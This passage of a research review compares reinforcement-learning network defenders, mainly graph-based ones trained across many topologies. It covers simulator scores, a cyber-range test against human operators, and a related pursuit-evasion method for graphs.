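In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error in a simulator, so training does not require computing equilibria. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) train a single defender for many network topologies, using a simulated company network from the second CAGE challenge, a public competition in automated cyber defence. The attacker follows one of two scripts, either heading straight for the most important server or exploring the network more widely. The defender can deploy decoys, among other actions. It loses points for compromised machines, and the best possible score is close to zero.

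A conventional defender reads the state of the network as a fixed list of numbers, so what it learns is tied to each host's position in the list. When Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the order of the hosts, the score of a leading conventional defender fell from −13 to −699 against the direct attacker and from −16 to −521 against the exploring one. Their own defender uses a graph neural network, which processes each host through its links to others, so the order doesn't matter. With or without shuffling, it scored −42 against the direct attacker and −20 against the exploring one, so the conventional defender was better on the unshuffled network.

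The best version of the graph-based defender coped well with up to 128 topologies, but its performance then declined:

| Topologies | Best version | Simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −34 | −36 |
| 64 | −29 | −394 |
| 128 | −48 | −431 |
| 256 | −132 | −813 |
| 1,024 | −178 | −876 |

The best version learns to represent topologies before it learns to act, while the simplest uses a less powerful network and learns both at once.

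In another test, the topology changed halfway through an attack. At the end, the conventional defender was losing 2.84 points per step, close to the maximum of 3, and the simplest graph-based version was losing 1.20. An older graph-based defender lost 1.07, so the advantage came from representing the network as a graph, and Ramamurthy and Dhir's additions did not improve on that here. A conventional defender trained in advance on the new topology lost 0.59, but someone would have to switch to it at the right moment. The graph-based defender had also trained on the new topology, so this test measures adaptation to a familiar network.

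Ramamurthy and Dhir report that their method needs 3 to 10 times as much training as other leading defenders. They do not compute an equilibrium or train an attacker to exploit the defender, so their scores measure its performance against two scripted attackers and do not guarantee its performance against others. The defender scored well on a network of 1,000 hosts, but the scripted attackers rarely reached the important server there, and Ramamurthy and Dhir note how hard it is to design a good attacker for a large network.

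### Later tests

Results from a simulator may not carry over to real machines. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained graph-based defenders in simulation and then tested them on 37 virtual machines running real software. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, and the defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. Both intrusions and lost services added to the defender's cost. With simulated employees at work on the network, the average costs were:

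| Defender | Attacker on the fastest route | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Learned defender, trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned defender, trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Only five people took part, but they did far better than every automated defender. Against the attacker that took the fastest route, doing nothing had a lower cost than any automated defence. The automated defenders often reacted to false alerts caused by ordinary work and shut down machines that nobody had attacked. Training them with false alerts more than halved the cost in that case.

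Nyberg and colleagues also removed some of three hosts at random before each attack, which had no significant effect on any defender. This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The attacker that takes the fastest route targeted none of the three hosts, so for that attacker the changes resembled removing hosts off its path. The topology also stayed fixed during each attack. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) finds a similar problem in the literature on learned attackers. Many studies vary the network, but not all of them report how much performance drops on unseen networks or change only one thing at a time.

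The closest work to a learned solver for Markov games on new graphs comes from pursuit and evasion. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a team of pursuers to catch an evader who moves along the edges of a graph. The method computes an equilibrium for each training graph, trains the pursuers against the equilibrium evader, and rewards them for imitating the equilibrium pursuers. The test graphs are separate from the training graphs and include street maps of Times Square and the area around the Sydney Opera House. On ten test graphs, two learned pursuers caught the optimal evader in 60% to 100% of attempts. Optimal pursuers always caught it, while pursuers who took the shortest path caught it in 17% of attempts or fewer on eight of the ten graphs.

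Pursuers trained only to imitate the equilibrium did clearly worse, and those trained only through practice learned less efficiently. The language models of Sayed and colleagues learn only by imitation, so adding a training reward for low exploitability would be an obvious next experiment. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) instead uses a reinforcement-learning engine to analyse the network's structure and a language model for other tasks.

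The pursuit game is easier than honeypot placement in one important respect, because both players see everything and Lu and colleagues use equilibria in which each player has a single best move in every position. A honeypot defender has to learn the right probabilities as well as the right edges, because an attacker can exploit any placement it can predict.
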